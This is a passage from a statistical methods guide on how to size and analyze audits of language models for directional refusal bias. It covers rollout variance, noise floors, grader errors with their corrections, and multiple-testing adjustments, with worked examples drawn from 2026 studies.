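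|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 points | 1.56 points |
| 10 | 0.44 points | 0.83 points |
| 100 | 0.14 points | 0.71 points |

With 100 rollouts per prompt, an observed bias of 1 point would be about seven standard errors from zero for these 400 pairs, but only 1.4 standard errors from zero, and not significant, for requests of this kind in general. Both conclusions can be correct, because a different set of 400 requests could easily show no bias or a bias in the opposite direction.

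An auditor may also draw a random sample from a finite bank of prompts and make a claim about the whole bank. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that the between-prompt part of the variance is then multiplied by 1 − M/N₀, where M is the number of prompts in the sample and N₀ the number in the bank. With 400 pairs from a bank of 500, only a fifth of that part remains.

### Why rollouts are not independent observations

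Ten rollouts of 400 pairs produce 4,000 differences, and it is tempting to analyze them as 4,000 pairs. But the ten differences from one pair resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance as the share of the variance that lies between prompts:

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²)

The design effect is the factor by which the resemblance inflates the variance compared with independent observations:

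Design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × ρ

In the example, ρ is 0.2, so ten rollouts per prompt give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 4,000 differences give the same precision as 4,000/2.8, or about 1,430, independent ones. As K grows, the effective number approaches N/ρ, which is 2,000 here.

Treating the rollouts as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √2.8, or 1.67. If the model has no average bias on requests of this kind, the auditor will still report a bias 24% of the time instead of 5%. The false positive rate rises with the number of rollouts per prompt, reaching 67% at 100 rollouts. The simplest remedy is to average the difference over each pair's rollouts and calculate the standard error from the N averages.

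*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), for example, tested whether a run of earlier yes or no verdicts in a conversation changes a model's next verdict, using 12 models and 63 items to judge, such as code or forum comments. Temkit ran each condition ten times and correctly combined the ten runs into one score, which left 8,387 scores. But each item still contributed about 133 of them, from different models and kinds of conversation. The intraclass correlation within items was only 0.066, but with that many scores per item it gives a design effect of 1 + 132 × 0.066, or 9.7. The 8,387 scores are therefore equivalent to about 870 independent ones (864 by the formula as printed).

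Testing each item under more conditions would have added little, since the effective sample size can't exceed 63/0.066, or about 955. Adding more items would have raised that limit.

Temkit reports that 870 observations can detect an effect of about 0.10 standard deviations after correction for 22 tests. But 0.10 is roughly the detectable effect without the correction, and with it the figure is about 0.13. The observed effect was 0.17, so the main conclusion stands. The calculation also ignores the correlation between scores from the same model. This correlation is only 0.026, but each model contributed about 700 scores, so the design effect is about 19. For a claim about models beyond the 12 tested, the data are therefore equivalent to at most about 440 independent observations.

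In one of the study's narrower results, on content moderation, the ordinary test gave a corrected p-value below 10⁻⁷. But an interval based on resampling whole items ran from −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero, so the result depends heavily on which 21 comments were included.

The same formula applies to prompts that share a topic or template, with the number of prompts in each group in place of K. Miller found that accounting for the correlation between questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension test. In Anthropic's political evaluation, where each topic seems to appear in nine pairs, even an intraclass correlation of 0.1 would make the 1,350 pairs equivalent to 750 independent ones.

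### Using token probabilities instead of rollouts

An auditor can sometimes remove the sampling variance while running each prompt only once. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it samples one. If the answer is a single token, such as "yes" or "no", the auditor can record that token's probability instead of the sampled answer. A model that answers "no" with probability 0.2 then scores 0.2, which is the average that repeated rollouts would approach.

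Miller recommends this wherever possible. In his example with evenly spread difficulty, it cuts the variance by two thirds, the most that any number of rollouts could achieve. In the auditor's example, it would reduce the number of pairs from 306 to 62.

The method fails if the model reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final token then depends on the reasoning, which is itself a random sample. It also fails for most free-form responses. For example, "I" can begin both a refusal and a helpful answer, so its probability reveals little about refusal. An auditor could instead ask the model whether it would help, yes or no, but its answer may not match how it handles the request itself.

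Access to token probabilities can be another obstacle. Temkit first ran an experiment with them on only one of the 12 models, because only OpenAI's interface offered them at a reasonable cost.

### How often a model disagrees with itself

Many audits report a flip rate, also called the discordance rate, which is how often the response changes when the side changes. Some flips would happen even if the side stayed the same, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. The noise floor is how often the response changes when the same prompt is repeated.

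*Instability Floors* measured how often AI agents that make clinical decisions contradict themselves across repeated runs. The researchers wrote 16 fictional patient cases and ran each one ten times without changing anything. In each run, the agent made six yes-or-no decisions, including whether to admit the patient and whether to prescribe an opioid. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so there were 16 × 6 × 45 = 4,320 comparisons. The main model, which its interface identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, contradicted itself in 374 of them, a floor of 8.7% (95% interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

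The floor varied with the decision, from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The researchers gave the agent no criteria for advising caution, so the high figure may reflect a vague question as much as an unstable model. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same result in all ten runs, so the floor came entirely from the other 21.

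| Model | Noise floor |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 23.7% |

The two smallest models of known size, Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, are at opposite ends of the range, so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size. The models also ran at different default settings, which may explain part of the spread.

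A small pilot shows why the floor matters. The researchers changed the patient's description in four cases, and the largest contrast, for a Black woman on Medicaid, flipped 6 of 24 decisions. That might look like evidence of bias, but repeating the original description flipped 5 of 24. (The pilot also had a wording error in its reference prompts, so neither number is a usable estimate.)

### Flip rate, floor and bias

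The flip rate has an exact relationship to the floor. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability p_A when it names A and p_B when it names B. With one rollout of each, the expected flip rate is

d = p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A) = p_A + p_B − 2p_A × p_B

Two rollouts of the same prompt differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average floor of the two prompts is

f = ½ × [2p_A(1 − p_A) + 2p_B(1 − p_B)] = p_A + p_B − p_A² − p_B²

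Subtracting gives

d − f = p_A² + p_B² − 2p_A × p_B = (p_A − p_B)² = δ²

The expected flip rate is therefore the average floor plus the square of the bias. If the model refuses a request 20% of the time for A and 10% for B, the floors are 32% and 18%, which average 25%. The bias is 0.1, so the expected flip rate is 25% plus 0.1², or 26%. The model refuses twice as often for A, but this adds only one percentage point to the flip rate.

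The floor has to be calculated using both sides. A flip rate of 26% looks like a large effect when compared with B's floor of 18%, but when compared with A's floor of 32%, it seems to show that changing the side makes the model more consistent.

The bias is much easier to detect from the direction of the flips than from their rate. In this example, the model refuses only A's request in 18% of pairs and only B's in 8%, a split of 69:31. If every pair had these probabilities, a signed test such as the exact McNemar test would need about 200 pairs for a power of 0.80. Distinguishing the 26% flip rate from a floor of 25% would take nearly 15,000 pairs, even if the auditor knew the floor exactly.

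*Instability Floors* checked the signed test by simulation, using refusal-like probabilities from its main model. When the probability of an action rose by 10 points in every case, the exact McNemar test had power of 0.44 with 100 cases and 0.94 with 300. When it rose in half the cases and fell in the other half, the flip rate was almost the same, but the test with 300 cases was significant only 5% of the time. An auditor needs repeated rollouts of both prompts in each pair to find opposing effects like these.

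### Sizing an audit from the floor

If there is no bias, the floor is also the discordance rate, which gives a quick way to plan. *Instability Floors* uses a target of 25 discordant pairs:

N = 25/floor

For the main model, the floor is 8.66%, so the auditor needs 25/0.0866, or 289, cases. The requirement varies by decision, from 140 cases for the controlled-drug warning to 1,125 for intensive care. It also depends on how accurately the auditor has estimated the floor. An earlier pass with only four cases put the floor at 13.6%, which would have given a requirement of 184 cases.

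The paper stresses that these are expected counts, not a power calculation. About half of audits sized to expect 25 discordant pairs would get fewer. Even with 25, an exact two-sided test has a power of at least 0.80 only for splits of about 77:23 or more uneven. An auditor looking for a 60:40 split needs 199 discordant pairs, or about 2,300 cases at the same floor. The floor is a useful guess for d when no pilot of the actual comparison exists, but the target number of discordant pairs should depend on the split the auditor wants to detect.

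When a model has a floor of 8.7%, that share of individual answers changes, but the changes go both ways and largely cancel. With 300 pairs and no bias, the difference between the two refusal rates has a standard error of only about 1.7 percentage points, so the floor is not a margin of error for the bias.

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) measured the noise in choice rates directly in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. The models they tested chose between two groups or courses of action, with and without a short cue that favored one of them. Repeating the runs without a cue changed the choice rates by an average of 1.1, 1.7 and 2.5 points on the three benchmarks. The cues changed them by 12 to 18 points, far more than noise would explain.

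### Majority votes shrink a gap between low rates

Some audits run each prompt several times and keep only the majority outcome. This makes the results look more stable. In *Instability Floors*, voting over five runs lowered the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%. But a vote can also hide the bias. If the model refuses a request with probability p, at least three of five rollouts are refusals with probability

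10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Scoring each prompt by majority vote over five independent rollouts turns rates of 10% and 20% into 0.9% and 5.8%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to about 5. Near 50% the gap widens instead, and rates of 45% and 55% become 41% and 59%.

| Method | Rates for B and A | Pairs for a power of 0.80 | Total responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rollout | 10% and 20% | about 200 | about 400 |
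| Majority of five | 0.9% and 5.8% | about 210 | about 2,100 |
| Average of five | 10% and 20% | about 40 | about 400 |

The table assumes that every request has the same refusal probabilities. Under that assumption, voting over five rollouts requires slightly more pairs than using a single rollout, even though it uses five times as many responses per pair. Averaging the five rollouts keeps the gap at 10 points and requires a fifth as many pairs as a single rollout. If the bias varied between requests, averaging would save less, but it would still avoid discarding the minority responses that a refusal audit is meant to find.

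The Qistas protocol takes the majority result of three rollouts, which would turn refusal rates of 10% and 20% into 2.8% and 10.4%. Majority voting suits a question about what a model usually does, but comparing the average refusal rates within each pair would be better for detecting directional bias in rare refusals.

### Temperature zero tests a different policy

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model choose the most likely token at every step. If the decision to refuse depended on one token, a model that refuses 10% of B's requests and 20% of A's at its normal temperature would refuse none at temperature zero, and the bias would disappear from the data. A model that normally refuses 45% of B's requests and 55% of A's would refuse none of B's and all of A's. An audit at temperature zero can therefore miss a real bias or exaggerate a small one. It is the right test only if the deployed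 system also runs at that setting.

Setting the temperature to zero may not improve precision. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, temperature zero turns every question into a certain yes or no. The sampling variance of 1/6 disappears, but the between-question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single rollout at normal temperature, but repeated rollouts can no longer reduce it. Ning and colleagues found the same pattern in practice. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to zero cut disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, while the standard error of their comparison stayed at about 2.4 points.

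In *Instability Floors*, setting the temperature to zero removed the noise floor for three of the four models run on the researchers' own computer and lowered it to 2.7% for the fourth. A model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers 2.3% of the time.

### Paraphrases as a second baseline

Repeating a prompt unchanged measures only sampling noise. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the wording as well as the gender, and a model may react to any small change in wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares gender changes with paraphrases that alter a similar share of the tokens but keep the meaning.

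The study used 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. Changing the gender flipped 14.9% of the answers of a model with 8 billion parameters, while paraphrasing flipped 14.1% (p = 0.27). For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0% (p = 0.04). Without the paraphrasing baseline, a reader might have taken the 14.9% as the size of the gender bias.

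Paraphrases used as a baseline need to match the size of the edit being tested. For one medical question, the flip rate was 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens and 14% when they changed 60%. The paraphrase baseline was also stricter than one based on sampling noise. When Yang and colleagues reanalyzed a study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, 14 of 24 effects exceeded sampling noise, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of paraphrasing.

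However, the similar flip rates are weak evidence that gender had no effect. If flips from the two kinds of edit are unrelated, 919 questions can reliably detect only a gap of about 4 points or more between the rates. The rates also don't measure direction. For yes-or-no answers, a uniform 9-point shift toward one answer would produce a gap of about 0.8 points if the paraphrases shifted nothing (0.09² ≈ 0.008).

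In simulations by Yang and colleagues, flip rate and two other measures based on final answers had low power. The Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the token probabilities moved, were far more powerful. They register a drop in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, which usually leaves the answer unchanged. When 99 of 100 answers were the same, two of the answer-based measures detected nothing at any effect size, while the divergences still worked. This matters for audits of rare refusals, where nearly all the answers are alike.

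Both divergences measure how much the probabilities moved but not in which direction. To measure direction, the researchers used a regression on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. They asked models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse, then swapped the gender. Across 1,724 biographies, swapping the gender flipped Qwen3-8B's answer 0.3 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.09). But in the regression, changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.55, with a p-value far below 10⁻²⁰.

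For a directional audit, the signed change in log-odds is therefore the best of these measures when token probabilities are available and the answer is a single token. An auditor of free-form refusals has to use rollouts, and the closest substitute is the signed difference in average refusal rates. Running paraphrases of each side's prompts shows how much of that difference could come from wording alone.

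## How grading errors change the required sample

The sample size calculations so far assume that the auditor knows which responses are refusals. In a large audit, another language model usually grades the responses, and its mistakes can hide a bias or make one appear where none exists.

### The rate a grader reports

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the probability that it labels a real refusal as a refusal. Its specificity (Sp) is the probability that it labels any other response as not a refusal. If the true refusal rate is p, the grader reports on average

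p' = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The refusal rate a grader reports includes both the refusals it catches and its false positives. When refusals are rare, almost every response is a non-refusal that the grader could wrongly flag. At a true refusal rate of 1%, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 correctly flags 0.9% of all responses and wrongly flags 1.98%. It therefore reports a rate of 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the responses it flags are not refusals.

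If the true rate for the other side is 3%, the grader reports 4.6%. Equal error rates on both sides multiply every gap by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.88 here, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.76. The false positives also add noise. Together these effects raise the requirement from about 765 to 1,830 prompts per independent set. (The calculations use the independent-set formula with a single variance for the threshold and the power.)

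| Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rates | Prompts per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0% and 3.0% | 765 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.9% and 2.7% | 850 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.9% and 3.7% | 1,335 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.9% and 4.6% | 1,830 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.9% and 7.6% | 3,390 |

When refusals are rare, missing one refusal in ten adds little to the required sample, but wrongly flagging one ordinary response in fifty more than doubles it. When refusals are common, the same error rates increase the sample much less. A grader that makes both errors needs about 490 prompts per set to distinguish a 40% refusal rate from a 50% rate, compared with 385 for a perfect grader.

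Grading errors also raise the sample size needed for matched pairs, because a false positive on one side turns a matching pair into a discordant one. If this grader's errors on the two responses are independent, the original auditor's rate of discordant pairs rises from 10% to 12.7%, and the split among those pairs narrows from 75:25 to 67:33. The audit then needs about 513 pairs instead of 312.

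In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a model looked for hate speech in machine-written text. It caught 91.8% of the hateful samples, and 81.7% of the samples it flagged were hateful. Nearly half of all the samples were hateful, and the published figures imply that the model flagged about 18% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if only 1% of the samples had been hateful, about 5% of its flags would have been correct.

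Not every grader errs in this direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the opposite. An auditor therefore has to measure both error rates. Overall accuracy is not enough, because a grader that never reports a refusal is 98% accurate when 2% of responses are refusals.

### Graders that favor a side

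As long as the error rates are the same for both sides, an unbiased model still produces equal reported rates. The errors cost power but don't create a bias. Unequal error rates do. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the grader's net error for one side as

b = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) − (1 − Se) × p

and shows that the reported difference between the sides is the true difference plus b_A − b_B. Suppose a model refuses 1% of requests about each side, and the grader's specificity is 0.97 for A and 0.98 for B. The reported rates are 3.9% and 2.9%, a false bias of one percentage point. A 10-point difference in sensitivity would add only 0.1 points, because there are so few refusals to miss.

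More responses make this worse, because the estimate becomes more precise but converges on the wrong value. With 1,000 responses per side, the auditor would report a bias in this unbiased model 23% of the time. That rises to 78% with 5,000 and 97% with 10,000.

Crayton looked for such errors in a study of how six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. An automatic grader flagged responses that made unsupported claims. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.92 when pooled over six kinds of prompt. But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one kind of prompt to 33.3% for another, although the samples were too small to establish that the true rates differed (p = 0.11).

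The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases. According to the automatic grader, a follow-up expressing confidence in the model's knowledge produced 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral follow-up. When a second model, which Crayton used as the reference, graded the responses, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The first estimate was 7.0 points higher than the reference (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons had the same direction under both graders. The study shows that the choice of grader can change a result, but it can't establish which grader was right because no human labeled the responses.

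Graders can agree closely and still share a bias. The three graders in *PoliticsBench* (2026) agreed closely, yet they gave a deliberately balanced response an average score of 15.5 towards the left, on a scale where a clearly left-leaning response got 50.1. A constant offset like this cancels when an auditor compares two sides, but it would mislead one who compares a single average with zero.

A more direct check is to hide the side from the grader. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) swapped the countries in legal questions about international conflicts and had Claude Opus 4.5 score how unevenly each model treated them, from 0 to 15. They then had a subset graded again with the country names masked. Masking lowered the scores for countries in conflict or tension by 0.20 points more than those for fictional countries. That difference is about a tenth of the largest gap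 they found between contested and control countries (2.11 points), but 40% of the smallest (0.50). They also had two people rate 50 pairs without seeing the grader's scores. A sample of that size can expose a poor grader but is far too small to detect a slight bias.

### Typos that look like bias

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, tested whether spelling and punctuation affect a grader's verdict. They used 3,822 model-written responses, built from 42 questions and 91 pairs of names. One question described two employees on a double shift, one of whom was exhausted by noon, and asked who "lacked the stamina". Four graders decided whether each response supported the first person, the second or neither. The researchers then altered the text with typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation, colloquial particles, or a combination of the first three, at five intensities.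 They compared each grader's verdict on the altered text with its verdict on the clean text.

The table shows the changes at 30% intensity, which the researchers consider closest to real user text. Bias is "fabricated" when the verdict moves from neither person to one of them, and "erased" when it moves the other way.

| Grader | Typos: fabricated | Typos: erased | Combined: fabricated | Combined: erased |
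|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 | 288 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 | 178 | 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 | 36 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 28 | 38 |

Ryu and colleagues checked the asymmetry with a two-sided binomial test against an even split, the same test that an auditor applies to discordant pairs. The asymmetry was significant for Llama and Qwen in both conditions and for Gemma with typos (all p < 0.001).

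Responses to the same question are related, so the paper also counts each of the 42 questions once, by whether fabrication or erasure was more common. Under combined noise, fabrication was more common on 41 questions for Llama, with one tie, and on 39 for Qwen, with erasure more common on one. For Gemma, fabrication was more common on 14 questions and erasure on 6, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.12). The result is therefore solid for the two weaker graders. For GPT-5.4, the paper describes the two directions as converging to parity, but 54 changes can reliably detect only a split of about 69:31 or more uneven, so a moderate asymmetry could remain.

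Typos moved about 11% of Llama's neutral verdicts to one of the two people. If both sides' responses contained equally many typos, an audit would mainly need a larger sample. If only one side's responses contained typos, this grader could produce a gap of around 11 points between responses that mean the same thing. An audit that compares dialect with standard language might have this problem, although the study changed only spelling, punctuation and particles and did not test dialect grammar. It also didn't check whether the verdicts that moved followed stereotypes, or whether the verdicts on text without typos were correct.

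### How many responses people need to label

To measure a grader's errors, people have to label a validation sample without seeing the grader's verdicts or, ideally, the names of the sides. The sample size needed depends on the smallest false bias that would matter. Detecting a difference between specificities of 0.98 and 0.97 with a power of 0.80 takes about 3,820 non-refusal responses per side. Larger differences take far fewer. Crayton estimates 292 per condition to detect a 10-point difference between false positive rates of around 20% and 30%.

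Without any grader, 765 human-labeled responses per side would detect the 2-point bias, so labeling 3,820 per side makes no sense. When refusals are rare, it takes much less work to have people check only the responses that the grader flags. This removes all the false positives, whatever the grader's specificity, and leaves only the missed refusals. In the example, the audit then needs about 850 prompts per side, and people check the roughly 64 of those 1,700 responses that the grader flags.

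The grader may still miss more refusals on one side than the other. If the true refusal rate is 3% for both sides but the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B, the confirmed rates are 2.7% and 2.1%. Detecting such a difference in sensitivity takes about 60 real refusals from each side. At a refusal rate of 1%, a random sample would need 6,000 responses per side to include that many.

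Auditors therefore have to enrich the validation sample with likely refusals. *The As-If Machine* (2026) did this when a model coded written responses for a feature that it found in only 10.3% of them. A random sample of 200 would have contained about 20 positive cases. According to the paper, selecting cases by the model's own labels can inflate its apparent accuracy. In an audit, this can happen because the refusals that the grader flagged provide no information about those it missed.

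Adding a second grader can help find errors that the first one missed. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a person labeled all 252 responses on which two graders disagreed and 252 on which they agreed. The researchers then weighted the two groups by how common they were in the full data. The weighting is needed because a sample chosen this way contains a larger share of hard cases than the audit does. In Crayton's study, 67% of the grader's flags for the neutral prompt were correct in a sample of mostly difficult responses, compared with 96% in a balanced one.

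### Correcting the estimate

If the auditor knows the error rates, solving the formula for the reported rate gives the true one:

p = (p' + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, brought it to model graders, with a confidence interval based on the variance

[p'(1 − p')/n + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

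where n is the number of graded responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-refusals and refusals in the validation sample. In their simulations with a weak grader, intervals from uncorrected rates almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time.

The last two terms in the brackets account for uncertainty from the validation sample, which can be large. If the auditor grades 1,830 responses per side and validates the grader on 1,000 non-refusals and 50 refusals from each side, this uncertainty raises the standard error of the corrected difference from 0.71 to 1.01 points and lowers the power from 0.80 to about 0.51. An auditor who treated the estimated error rates as exact would find a bias in an unbiased model roughly 15% to 20% of the time. Crayton's correction used only 48 labeled responses per condition. It reduced an apparent difference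 of 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

Simulation is an alternative to the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated its grader's sensitivity from 70 cases and its specificity from 94. It drew new values for both in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples, so that the final interval included the uncertainty in these estimates.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) skips the error rates. It takes the grader's average over all responses and subtracts its average error on a human-labeled random sample. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human-labeled rate and adjusts it by

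λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate on the labeled sample)

where the weight λ is smaller for a worse grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. Their variance formulas give the number of human labels needed to distinguish refusal rates of 1% and 3%, if the grader has the same error rates as before and automatic grading is unlimited and free:

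| Method | Human-labeled responses per side |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 765 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,065 |
| PPI | 835 |
| PPI++ | 420 |

At these rates, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the grader. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, likewise found that a grader must be more accurate to beat human labels alone when failures are rarer. They test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a threshold that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's error rates, so the test is stricter when human labels are scarce.

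Auditors should estimate the grader's errors separately for each side, whichever method they choose. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. The raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The same correction with separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points.

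Fiedler recommends reporting Se + Sp − 1 for each side, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, but a shared correction can still be wrong when the interval includes zero. On the math questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction produced a significant difference of −8.9 points when the true difference was 0.3.

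With matched pairs, the auditor can apply PPI++ directly to the pair scores of +1, 0 and −1. People label both responses in a random sample of pairs, and the correction uses those labels to measure the grader's error in the difference, including any tendency to favor a side. The labeled pairs have to be representative of the audit, or weighted to match it. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen also works with a validation sample that has a different refusal rate, if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But it can't recover the true rate when the grader reports no refusals at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that caught about a fifth of the known types of failure and reported a failure rate of 0% on one batch. Without human labels, that result put no limit on the true rate.

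## Testing many biases and stopping early

Auditors usually test a model for more than one bias, such as unequal treatment of nationalities, religions, political parties or dialects, and each test can produce a false positive. If the model has no bias and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at a significance level of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 tests it is 92%.

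The number of tests grows quickly. Comparing 10 nationalities with one another takes 45 tests, and doing so for seven models takes 315. If an auditor reports only the significant results and doesn't say how many tests were run, readers can't judge those results.

### Three corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a significance level of 0.05, each p-value must be at or below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false finding among all the tests, at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

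The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that p-value and all larger ones as not significant. Holm never finds fewer biases than Bonferroni, so it is the better choice for analyzing results. Bonferroni is still convenient for planning, because Holm's later limits apply only if the earlier tests are significant.

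The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. It compares the i-th smallest of k p-values with 0.05 × i/k, finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. An auditor who reports 40 biases should expect about two of them to be false, without knowing which. That is acceptable for a first screen, but a public claim about one particular bias needs the Holm correction.

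### Twelve tests with ten games per language

*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) tested whether the language of a simulated maritime crisis changes how models behave. Six models played the parties to the dispute in ten games in English and ten in Turkish. GPT-4o scored their public statements for coercive rhetoric and for concessions, which gave 12 tests. Each game had five rounds, and Mehmetcik correctly averaged the scores within games, leaving 10 independent observations per language for each test.

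The table applies the three corrections to the five smallest p-values. The other seven were all 0.071 or higher.

| Model and score | Printed p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4, coercion | 0.002 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coercion | 0.005 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| DeepSeek-R1, coercion | 0.006 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
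| Mistral Large, concessions | 0.009 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| Mistral Large, coercion | 0.017 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |

Llama-4 was more coercive in Turkish, and this is the only result that is significant under Bonferroni and Holm. All five results are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Mehmetcik reports three significant results under Holm, but that doesn't match the printed p-values, because Gemini's p-value is above its Holm threshold and the procedure stops there.

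DeepSeek's p-value may be a misprint, however, because its effect size implies a value of about 0.001. If 0.001 is correct, DeepSeek and Llama-4 both pass, and Gemini's 0.005 falls exactly on the third limit. Only Llama-4 passes whichever DeepSeek value is correct.

A sample this small can detect only very large differences. Mehmetcik measured effects with Cliff's delta, the probability that a Turkish game scores higher than an English one minus the probability of the reverse. Llama-4's delta was 0.80. In the study's simulations, the power at the first Holm limit was 0.88 for an effect of 0.80 but only 0.18 for an effect of 0.38. Mehmetcik suggests 25 to 30 games per language for medium effects. By a standard approximation, detecting an effect of 0.38 at the first Holm limit with a power of 0.80 would take about 60 games per language.

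### The cost of a stricter level

The required sample is roughly proportional to (z_(α/2) + z_β)². Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.001 raises z_(α/2) from 1.96 to 3.29, so the sample grows by a factor of

(3.29 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.2

The smallest number of discordant pairs that can give a significant result also rises from 6 to 11, because 11 unanimous pairs have a p-value of 2/2¹¹, or just under 0.001.

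| Tests | Bonferroni level | Sample relative to one test | Informative answers to detect 75:25 | Fewest that can be significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 29 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 44 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1.9 | 57 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 2.2 | 65 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 3.1 | 92 | 16 |

As the number of tests grows, the correction increases the required sample size only slowly. Going from 50 tests to 1,000 adds about 40% to the sample each test needs. Dividing the data among tests is usually the greater problem. The original auditor's 400 pairs included 40 discordant ones. Spread evenly over 20 topics, that would leave two per topic, but a topic needs at least ten to reach significance after correction, even if they all point the same way.

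An auditor can reduce the sample size needed by screening 50 topics with a lenient threshold and then testing the five that look most biased on new prompts. A significance level of 0.01 is strict enough for the second round, provided it doesn't reuse data from the first.

Before seeing the p-values, the auditor also has to decide which tests belong to the same family. In a ranking of ten models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* treats the nine comparisons between neighbors and the 45 comparisons between all pairs as two separate families. For the paper's 40 comparisons on another leaderboard, the Bonferroni correction multiplied the required sample size by 2.11 and raised the number of unresolved comparisons from 11 to 14.

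### Checking the results too often

Checking the same dataset repeatedly as it grows also produces false findings. Suppose the model has no directional bias and the auditor runs the exact test after 6, 9, 12 and 15 informative answers, stopping at the first significant result. At six answers, 2 of the 64 possible sequences are significant, or 3.1%. At nine, 20 of the 512 sequences are significant, but in 8 of these the first six answers all agreed, so the auditor would already have stopped. The other 12 are new false positives, which add 2.3% and bring the total to 5.5% by the second check.

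| Informative answers | False positive rate of this check alone | Chance of a false finding so far |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 3.9% | 5.5% |
| 12 | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| 15 | 3.5% | 8.2% |

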